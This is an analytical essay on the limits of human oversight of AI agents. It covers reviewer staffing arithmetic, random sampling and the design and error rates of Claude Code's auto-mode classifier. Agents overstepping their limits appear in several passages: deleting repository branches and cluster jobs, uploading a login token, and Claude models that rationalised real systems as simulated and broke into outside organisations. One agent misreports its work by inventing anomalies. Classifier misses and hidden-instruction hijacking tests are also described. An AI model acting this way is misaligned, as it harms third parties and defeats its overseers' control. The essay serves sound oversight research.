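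Agents also decide for themselves when to involve a person, which is already a form of selective review. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not recognize that it needs to ask.

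### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic cites this figure and approval fatigue in explaining why it built an automatic check that can replace the prompts. The 93% covers only actions that trigger a prompt, which by default are running commands and modifying files. Users can also approve some kinds of action in advance.

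It is tempting to conclude that users click "approve" without looking. Some surely do, but an attentive user with a well-behaved agent would also accept nearly everything. The share of prompts that users refuse depends on three unknown quantities:

refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f

Here d is the share of prompts that the user should refuse, c is the share of those that the user refuses, and f is the share of acceptable prompts that the user refuses anyway, perhaps because they prefer a different approach. Very different values produce the same 7%. The table shows three invented cases of 1,000 prompts each.

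| | Bad commands | Bad commands refused | Acceptable commands refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive user | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| User who misses half the bad commands | 140 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| User who misses nearly all of them | 10 | 1 | 69 | 70 |

All three users accept 93% of prompts, but the first lets through no bad commands, the second lets through 70 and the third lets through 9. The third user is by far the worst at spotting bad commands but lets through far fewer than the second because the third user's agent rarely proposes any.

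To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a second person to review the commands that users accepted, much as colleagues reread randomly chosen scans in the neuroradiology study described earlier. Researchers could also plant commands that any careful user should refuse, and count how often users accept them. Response times would help too, since someone who approves a long command within a second hasn't read it.

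Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents went beyond what the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had approved these actions, so readers cannot judge from these incidents how well approval prompts work.

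### Reading the agent's own summary

A developer who skips the prompts may still review the work at the end, often starting with the agent's summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these summaries mention about one action in eleven, which would be five or six of the 61 actions in an average session in their data. People who had only the summary could recover about a fifth of the full log.

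A summary should leave out most actions, such as each file the agent opened. A more worrying finding is that summaries drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it, so a reader would be least likely to notice the change where it mattered. However, Pipeline Mag notes that the study's own validation check failed, which weakens this evidence, and that the researchers therefore call the summaries thin but not false.

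Many developers also read the changed code, but it doesn't show what else the agent did, such as trying three passwords or sending a file to an outside service.

### Company rules for high-risk actions

An organisation can require a person to approve high-risk actions even if everything else runs unattended. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) cites a survey by the software company JumpCloud in which the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. Over the same period, the share that let agents take such actions with no human in the loop rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review afterwards.

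JumpCloud sells tools for managing access to company systems, and Krishna's article advertises the full survey report as a guide to restoring control, so the company benefits if readers find the numbers alarming. The percentages also count organisations, so they don't show what share of high-risk actions a person reviewed. Until independent researchers survey organisations on the same question, the fall from 40% to 25% is only weak evidence of a trend.

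A survey of people who deploy agents, cited by Stein, suggests closer supervision: 68% limited how long their agents ran without human intervention, typically to ten steps at most. The question covered the number of steps, not the risk of each one, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts JumpCloud's. One prompt to Claude Code also sets off about ten steps, so many interactive coding sessions would stay within the limit even if the developer never looked at a command.

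## The size of the gap, counted in different units

Health planners work out how many staff a clinic needs from the amount of work and the time each piece of it should take. According to WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*, businesses used this principle long before health services took it up in the late 1990s. It works equally well for people who check agents:

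reviewers needed = actions × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ minutes in a working day

An organisation that cannot hire more reviewers can solve the same formula for the share reviewed, which gives the limit on coverage described earlier.

The size of the gap can change several hundredfold depending on what counts as one item to review and how long a review should take. Those two choices are harder to make than the calculation itself.

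### A hundred agents for one day

Suppose 100 agents work for eight hours, and each makes one tool call every ten seconds. Each agent makes 2,880 calls, and together they make 288,000. The work divides into 1,600 half-hour sessions of 180 calls each. Suppose also that 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and that each reviewer spends a full 480-minute working day reviewing.

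| What people review | Items per day | Minutes each | Reviewers needed | Share ten reviewers could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call, at the pace of six scans an hour | 288,000 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.17% |
| Every call, briefly | 288,000 | 0.5 | 300 | 3.3% |
| Every session | 1,600 | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Irreversible calls only | 2,304 | 2 | 10 | All |

British guidance once set an upper limit of six scans an hour, but reviewers shouldn't be expected to keep up that pace all day. That would mean 48 reviews in eight hours, and Ivanovic and colleagues recommend no more than 26 examinations per shift. Reviewing every call would take about 11,000 people at 26 calls a day each. If meetings and other duties left reviewers only six of their eight hours for reviewing, all the staffing figures would rise by a third.

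One call every ten seconds is a reasonable assumption for a busy agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents spent 2,783 hours responding to requests, an average of one call every 23 seconds, but a small number of slow calls account for much of that time. The median step, in which the model generates some text and usually makes one call, took about five seconds.

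But few of these agents were busy all day, because they spent most of their time waiting for the developers. Even with each wait capped at an hour, they averaged only about 56 calls an hour, or 450 in eight hours. A hundred such agents would make 45,000 calls a day, and reviewing each call for ten minutes would take about 940 reviewers instead of 6,000.

The example therefore fits agents that run unattended, and some of those projects are larger. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in which agents spent a week building a web browser. At the peak, several hundred agents typically ran at once. The agents made 10 million tool calls, about 1.4 million a day, and nobody intervened after the start. Spending ten minutes on each call would have taken almost 30,000 reviewers working all seven days. Cursor never meant outsiders to use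 the browser, so it had little reason to check every step.

### Images and tool calls

McDonald and colleagues calculated that radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in 2010 went through 16.1 images a minute. At that rate, a radiologist goes through about 7,700 images in eight hours, more than twice the number of calls one agent makes in the example. But the radiologist signs only about a dozen reports, because each examination contains some 640 images. If reviewers could go through tool calls at the same rate, about 37 people could get through all 288,000.

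That figure is close to the 33 people needed to review every session because reading a 180-call session in ten minutes means reading 18 calls a minute, nearly the radiologist's rate for images. The figure of 6,000 reviewers is for the same agents doing the same work, but it treats every call as a separate scan that needs its own ten minutes.

A single agent would need 60 reviewers at ten minutes per call, or a third of one reviewer at ten minutes per session. One person could therefore keep up with three agents by reviewing their sessions. Adding agents multiplies both staffing figures equally.

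Radiology's unit, the examination, is also partly a convention. Ivanovic and colleagues counted each accession number, the hospital's reference number for an examination, as one examination, so an MRI of the head combined with an MRI of its blood vessels counted as two.

Agents' work can be divided into units in more ways than a scan can. Zhu and colleagues split sessions into requests, each covering one instruction and everything the agent does in response. Requests averaged 10.8 calls. At that average, the 288,000 calls would make about 26,700 requests, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 111 people. Cursor's agents saved up to about 1,000 sets of code changes an hour. Even if they had kept up that peak rate around the clock, 500 reviewers a day could have spent ten minutes on each set.

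Individual calls also vary too much to make a good unit. About a quarter of the Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues could time used a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish, and a reviewer wouldn't need ten minutes to check a call that only waits.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of actions grow longer. It recommends that people make decisions at set points and review actions in batches. The figure of 6,000 is therefore a good argument against approving calls one by one, but it is little help in judging less demanding forms of oversight.

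### Can a reviewer treat a session as one case?

A serious objection to comparing calls with images is that an agent can change a system at any step, including in ways unrelated to its task. A reviewer who skims a session may therefore miss the one call that did damage. A scan, by contrast, shows one patient at one time, usually to answer one medical question, and the images do not change the patient.

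*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) gives an example from industrial maintenance. A user asked a group of agents to look for anomalies in the water flow of a cooling machine. The anomaly detector returned nothing, but the last agent reported that it had found anomalies. The final answer looked normal, and only someone who noticed the empty result in the middle of the log would have known that the agent had made it up. *Annotrace* (2026) likewise argues for labelling individual steps, because people who judge only the run as a whole count it as a success if the final answer is correct.

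Reading the whole log doesn't guarantee that people find the fault either. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read agents' failed sessions and picked the step that caused each failure. When two students reviewed the same session, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The students had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they knew every session had failed. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since a failure can have several causes.

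*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because their generic checks could not reveal them. Similarly, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly skimmed and took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct.

The objection shows that a quick look at a session is weak protection against a single bad step, but reviewing calls separately can also miss problems. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the significance of a step depends on what came before it. An email can be harmless or a serious leak depending on which files the agent read earlier, and a reviewer who sees only the email may not be able to tell which. Thousands of people reviewing isolated calls could therefore miss a problem that one person reading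 the whole session would catch.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring both whole episodes and individual steps. In high-risk fields, it treats the episode as the usual unit of harm, but some rules, such as never leaking secrets, must hold at every step. Software can check every call against such rules, which would leave people to review sessions.

Timing is a harder problem for session review, because irreversible calls need a check beforehand even if someone reads every session afterwards.

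### How long a session takes to review

The estimate of 33 reviewers depends on allowing ten minutes per session, and the available measurements suggest this is often too short. The human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* took about 8 to 12 minutes per run, but the paper's sample run has only four steps. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, took about 20 minutes to review a customer service run and 30 minutes to review a coding run, even though AI models had already marked the suspected errors and the reviewers only had to judge whether the marks were right.

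Pisupati and colleagues also cite earlier work on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, in which people needed about two hours to check and annotate one agent run in detail. An experienced engineer should be able to solve such a problem in about one hour.

| Minutes per session | Reviewers needed for 1,600 sessions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 30 | 100 |
| 120 | 400 |

If reviewing a session takes 30 minutes, every agent needs its own full-time reviewer. If it takes two hours, reviewing sessions requires more people than spending 30 seconds on every call. All these reviewers were producing research data, which requires more careful labelling than everyday supervision, so a workplace could probably spend less time per session. Still, an organisation that plans for ten minutes per session gives reviewers only enough time to skim the long ones.

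The failed search sessions in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). By a common rule of thumb, that is nearly 50,000 English words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. *SearchAuditor* calls reading such logs from end to end without guidance "prohibitively slow", and used a Claude model to suggest suspicious passages first.

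Sessions also vary widely in length. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 25 calls, but one in a hundred had more than 1,400. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each session would have 24 seconds per call in the median session and less than half a second per call in the longest 1%.

Shorter sessions don't necessarily reduce the number of reviewers needed, because the same work is then split into more sessions. *TraceDance* (2026) recorded an average of 52 calls per Claude Code session. If the 288,000 calls came in sessions of that length, there would be about 5,500 sessions, and spending ten minutes reviewing each would take 115 reviewers.

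### Reviewing only what nobody can undo

Ten people can review the irreversible calls in the example if each review takes two minutes. That assumed time may be too short if the reviewer has to read earlier steps to understand the call. At ten minutes per call, the work would require 48 reviewers, more than would be needed to review every session for ten minutes.

A reviewer could save time by reading a session once and judging all its irreversible calls together. If those calls were scattered at random, about 76% of the 180-call sessions would contain at least one. Reading these roughly 1,220 sessions at ten minutes each would take 25 people. The real number could be much smaller, since irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails. But at a company whose agents mainly do such jobs, far more than 0.8% of calls would be irreversible.

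Checking calls beforehand also requires spare capacity. With 10 reviewers, each would be busy 96% of the time, and agents would wait whenever several requests arrived together. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and variable review times, an agent would wait just over four minutes on average for a review to start. With 12 reviewers, the average wait would fall to under 20 seconds. If staffing covered only the average daily load, the delays would give agents' users a good reason to turn the checks off.

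The share of work that people need to review also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. At those rates and ten minutes per session, the 1,600 sessions would require 13 reviewers for the first system and 10 for the second.

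### What growth does to coverage

With a fixed number of reviewers, coverage halves each time the volume of work doubles. This is also true when only a fixed share of actions is selected for review. Ten people who spend two minutes on each review can handle 2,400 calls a day.

| Calls per day | Irreversible calls, at 0.8% | Share ten reviewers can check | Largest share of all calls they can check |
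|---|---|---|---|
| 288,000 | 2,304 | 100% | 0.83% |
| 576,000 | 4,608 | 52% | 0.42% |
| 1,152,000 | 9,216 | 26% | 0.21% |
| 2,304,000 | 18,432 | 13% | 0.10% |

After three doublings, the same team can check only about one call in 960. An automatic check could flag fewer calls to match the team's capacity, but whether that is safe depends on which calls it doesn't flag.

Growth of this size is realistic. According to Cursor's usage data, AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January 2026. The median pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes adding to a project, more than doubled in size, so reviewers must either take longer on each one or read less carefully. Running several agents at once is also normal among heavy users. In the most engaged group, 87% started a new chat while another agent was still working, compared with 25% of users between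 the median and the top tenth.

Naito (2026) shows in *Flow-by-Flow* that a review load growing by a constant percentage each year always eventually overtakes capacity growing by a constant amount. One-off improvements delay that point by less than one might expect. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years.

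In the example, reviewing sessions instead of individual calls cuts the number of reviewers by a factor of 180. If the volume of work tripled every year, the growth would cancel that reduction in less than five years. Nobody knows whether volume will keep growing that fast. Naito also describes the basic limit on review capacity as a hypothesis that still needs calibrating against real institutions.

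Naito's argument is also about places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It leaves out AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload and may be able to increase supervision to match. It also leaves out work machines can verify, which would include some code. A company running its own agents is more like the hospital than the patent office, since it can run fewer agents when its reviewers fall behind. A patent office can't stop other people's agents from writing applications, but it can limit how many it accepts, which is roughly what Naito proposes.

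The company may not want to slow down, though. Cursor's browser project originally had an integrator, an AI agent that checked and combined the work of all the others. It became a bottleneck for hundreds of agents, so Lin and colleagues removed it. A human reviewer in its place would have delayed the agents even more.

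## How actions are sorted before a person sees any

A team that can check only one call in several hundred has to choose which one. Companies usually combine several methods of choosing. Each method saves time by leaving different actions unread.

### Sorting by type

The method that takes the least work is an allowlist, a list of action types that always go ahead because they look harmless. Reading a file changes nothing, so nobody has to approve it. But earlier reads can make a later step, such as sending an email, dangerous, and the reviewer never sees them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code makes one small exception and normally prompts the user the first time an agent reads a file outside its working folders.

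An organisation can rank the remaining actions by how much harm they could do and whether it could be undone. Under the scheme in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), low-risk reads go ahead and are logged, while medium-risk operations must pass an automatic check. External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from the owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes human review of any action that is novel or in which the system has low confidence, so each action must be assessed individually as well as by type.

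An action's type is only a rough guide to its stakes. Fixing a typo on a web shop's help page and changing the shop's tax rates can both be one-line file edits, but only the second can overcharge every customer. If every payment ranks as high-risk, a company that issues small refunds all day will fill its reviewers' queue with low-stakes actions.

Companies can also rank whole agents by risk. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, recommend monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications far more closely than one that summarises meeting notes. They think companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets and should base the choice on risk instead. They argue against critics who would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them, because restrictions stop only the failures somebody predicted.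 Rankings have the same weakness, because companies could miss an unexpected failure by the meeting-notes agent, which they monitor less closely.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have shown they are reliable, but showing this takes a lot of reviewing when failures are rare. By a standard statistical rule, someone who checks *n* actions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. To show that fewer than one action in 10,000 is dangerous, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 actions without finding a dangerous one. At two minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours, and the result would apply only to the kind of work the agent was doing at the time.

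### Random samples

Random sampling doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which actions are dangerous. Network security teams have long used it. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of recording one in every 1,000 packets, the small units in which data crosses a network.

Random samples are good for measuring how often something happens but bad at catching a particular instance. The 100 agents in the earlier example make 288,000 calls a day. Nobody knows how many of those calls would be dangerous, but if the rate were one in 10,000, there would be about 29 a day. If the ten reviewers checked 2,400 randomly chosen calls a day, they would find about one dangerous call every four days, out of about 120 made in that time.

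Sampling is more likely to catch bad behaviour that recurs. A monitor that examines a random 0.2% of calls has a 0.2% chance of examining any given bad call, but a 63% chance of examining at least one of 500 bad calls.

Anthropic samples its own internal use in this way, with automatic monitors that check traffic afterwards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, gives the rates. One monitor covers all output from common agent software that includes the model's extended reasoning. Another covers 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of nearly everything else. A further automatic step removes false alarms, and about 50 agent runs a week reach a human researcher.

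No sample can include an action that nobody recorded. The same commentary describes a case in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

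### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure can flag problems that no list of risky action types would include. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines these requests with two other ways to involve a person. Fixed rules require review of certain actions, and the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, sends an alert when it detects something like unusual behaviour or mounting costs. The orchestrator also receives the agents' questions first and decides which to pass on, so a person may not see all of them.

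*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but cannot prevent it. The paper also finds that existing demonstrations do not establish how readily an agent should ask, especially when one person supervises many agents. If each of 100 agents asked one question an hour, a lone supervisor would get a question every 36 seconds on average.

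The method misses every mistake the agent is confident about. Some products also deliberately discourage questions. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. A separate automatic check does most of the sorting.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and began making it the default that August. One reason for the change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that users were by then approving 97% of prompts.

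The design in Anthropic's March article has three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and anything the user has chosen always to allow. These actions go straight ahead.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project. They also go ahead, because developers can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
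- Tier 3 covers everything else, including most commands, web requests and connections to outside services. These actions go to the classifier.

Many users had set up rules that allow almost any command, to avoid prompts. Auto mode suspends those rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

When a developer asks an agent to find out why a web shop charges the wrong tax, the agent searches the code under tier 1 and rewrites the calculation under tier 2. It may not reach the classifier until it runs the tests. The tests and whoever reviews the code afterwards have to check whether the new calculation is right, because nothing in auto mode does.

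In tier 3, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive rationale cannot influence the verdict. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Removing this material makes some mistakes harder to detect. If an agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

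More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. The classifier's decision to block an action should also depend on what the user authorised. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is supposed to block that deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else.

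When an action is blocked, the agent normally receives a reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. It shows a notification for each ordinary block, and the user can approve the action from a list but doesn't have to respond.

Unattended runs have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic ended these runs when they reached either limit. Under the looser rule in its current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

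### Error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
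| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step re-examines only what the fast filter has flagged, so it can release actions but never flag new ones. It removes about 95% of false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions the filter had caught.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

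With only 52 real cases, 17% means nine misses. The standard margin of error puts the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The difference between the fast filter and the full pipeline rests on five or six cases. (The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The test cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the test excluded dangerous actions that went unnoticed. If those actions are harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

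### Flags and misses for a hundred agents

Suppose all 288,000 daily calls in the example go through the classifier, 29 of them are dangerous, and a person spends two minutes on each call it flags.

| | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls flagged | about 24,500 | about 1,150 |
| Dangerous calls flagged | 27 | 24 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 2 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |
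| Reviewers needed | 102 | 5 |

The full pipeline makes the job manageable for a small team. Replacing it with the fast filter would require 97 more reviewers and catch three more dangerous calls a day, with about 7,800 extra reviews for each additional call caught. Few companies would hire that many people to prevent the deletion of a test file, though some might to prevent a day-long payment system outage.

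One way to be cautious with less review work is to use the strict filter only where a mistake would be permanent. In the example, 0.8% of calls are irreversible, which is 2,304 actions a day. If the fast filter flagged 8.5% of them, one person could review the flags, about 200, in less than a day. The real number of flags would probably be higher, because irreversible actions look more dangerous than file lookups.

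Nearly all the reviewers' work comes from false alarms, so the number of reviewers needed barely depends on how common dangerous calls are. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the full pipeline would need six reviewers instead of five, and precision would rise to 17%. But the pipeline would miss 49 dangerous calls a day, and a team that tracked only its workload would hardly notice the change.

Reviewers could look for the classifier's misses by sampling calls it did not flag. At the rates in the table, they would have to read about 58,000 such calls to find a dangerous one. Ten people working on this full-time would need more than three weeks.

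Auto mode itself would send hardly any of the flags to a person. The example's 1,600 daily sessions would average fewer than one flag each, far below the limit of 20. If false flags fell at random, three in a row would occur about once every 55 days across all the sessions. Real flags cluster because an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar, so people would be called more often. Still, most of the 24 dangerous calls would be blocked and left to the agent alone to deal with, and the five missed calls would run.

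Under this arrangement, if the classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent tries again without interrupting anyone. Users can set rules that always trigger a prompt for certain actions, so that a person decides. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The calculation probably overstates the number of flags, since tiers 1 and 2 let many calls skip the classifier. If all 180 calls in the example's sessions reached the classifier, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce at least one false flag in about half of the sessions. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions included a block of any kind. The same rate would produce that share if about 26 calls per session reached the classifier, though Gusto's sessions may also be shorter or its work more routine.

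### Newer tests, and other workloads

Anthropic's August article has newer results from different tests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, far more than the testers did. Its 11% miss rate may be lower than the earlier 17% partly because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than an overeager agent's attempt to be helpful.

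Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, which suggests that Anthropic had not just tuned it to the attacks it knew about. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work.

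Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read. None succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to keep manual review for the riskiest work, so the manual sessions may have contained more dangerous jobs. An AI model graded the harm, and its mistakes could also affect the comparison.

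The 0.4% false positive rate dates from March, and none of these tests updates it. The March tests used Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier model. The documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual one, and Anthropic has since added and changed rules. The deployed system could now make more or fewer errors of either kind.

Changing the workload can affect error rates more than changing the model. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed 81% of dangerous actions. Even among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and flagged 32% of the harmless ones. They attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload, and do not dispute Anthropic's figures. Most ordinary requests are presumably clearer, but a company whose staff give agents vague instructions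 about important systems should not plan around Anthropic's 17% miss rate.

### Harm spread over many steps

A classifier that judges one action at a time can approve every action in a series that is harmful overall. Suppose an agent that handles complaints may refund up to £20 without asking. If it issues 2,000 mistaken refunds of £20, the company loses £40,000, even though each refund looks routine.

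A running total would reveal that problem quickly. *Agent-Native Applications* gives this kind of tracking to the orchestrator, because it can see cost accumulating across a whole group of agents. Totals only work for what somebody has thought to add up, though, and a slow decline in a company's code quality has no obvious unit.

Auto mode treats a chain of commands as one action. Its classifier also receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, except simple lookups. When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's actions again at the end. If that review finds a problem, the first agent gets a warning along with the results, but the actions have already run.

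Harm spread over several sessions is harder to find. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, attackers have used stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and the company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who had chosen to have no data kept would lose some privacy in exchange for better detection.

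Checking longer stretches of activity also takes more resources. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that recording every tool call and reasoning step quickly becomes impractical. One remedy is to run a check that needs little computing on everything, and a more demanding check only on what the first one flags. Anthropic cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1% by doing this with a different set of classifiers, which check the text its models produce. But the second check can't catch problems that the first one misses.

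### When the stakes are wrongly labelled

Every method that sorts actions by stakes needs a person or system to identify the stakes. In tests where this information was wrong, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, as Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

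In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. If the instructions had been true, the models could not have harmed an outsider, and there would have been little reason to have a person approve each step. A ranking based on that description would have put real intrusions in the lowest tier.

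The models had evidence that the description was wrong. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, despite clear signs that they were real. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, but after further study concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It calls this biased reasoning and also found the models reckless.

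Anthropic then tested which of its automatic checks would have caught the first three incidents. None of the company's usual safeguards had been running, as is normal in tests of this kind.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | Would auto mode have stopped it, in Anthropic's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Probably |
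| Internal research model | 7% | Not reliably |

Anthropic suggests that the third run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode's instructions allow activities that are meant to be part of an exercise. If so, the classifier applied its rules correctly to a false description of the situation.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which examines activity afterwards, flagged about 1% of the Mythos 5 model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, including statements that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, at least where the agent might be wrong about its own situation.

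Relying on the agents to ask would not have worked well either. When researchers replayed key moments from the Opus 4.7 run, the model's reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. It acted on the real target in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the target system that access was forbidden cut that rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

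An agent's request to stop can protect people only if it reaches a person or program that can act on it. In the fourth incident, the model did try to stop after accidentally making its original target unreachable, but a fault in the test software kept its command to abandon the task from working. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into a third party's machine.

The conditions were unusual because the models, unlike an agent fixing a web shop, had instructions to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but the labelling mistake can also happen in ordinary work. Anthropic's March article lists mistaking a shared resource for a test copy as an honest error an agent might make, and people can make it too. A company can reduce the risk by directly checking facts such as whether a network connection is open, rather than relying on the agent or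 its instructions. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

Accurate labels are not enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

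Anthropic also had to sort test records to find the four incidents. Its original search covered about 141,000 records, but an AI agent had helped select them and had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases as serious. People would have needed more than 300,000 hours to read the 9.2 million records at two minutes each.

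## What happens when people review only what a machine selects

The staffing estimates for auto mode's flags assume that reviewers judge each flag correctly. Cancer screening is a good test of that assumption because machines have directed screeners' attention for over 20 years and researchers can count the cancers people missed. In American smear laboratories, the benefit of the machines disappeared when screeners used them to review more slides. But in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, sorting by machine cut the reading by almost half, and radiologists found more cancers.

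### The 100-slide limit

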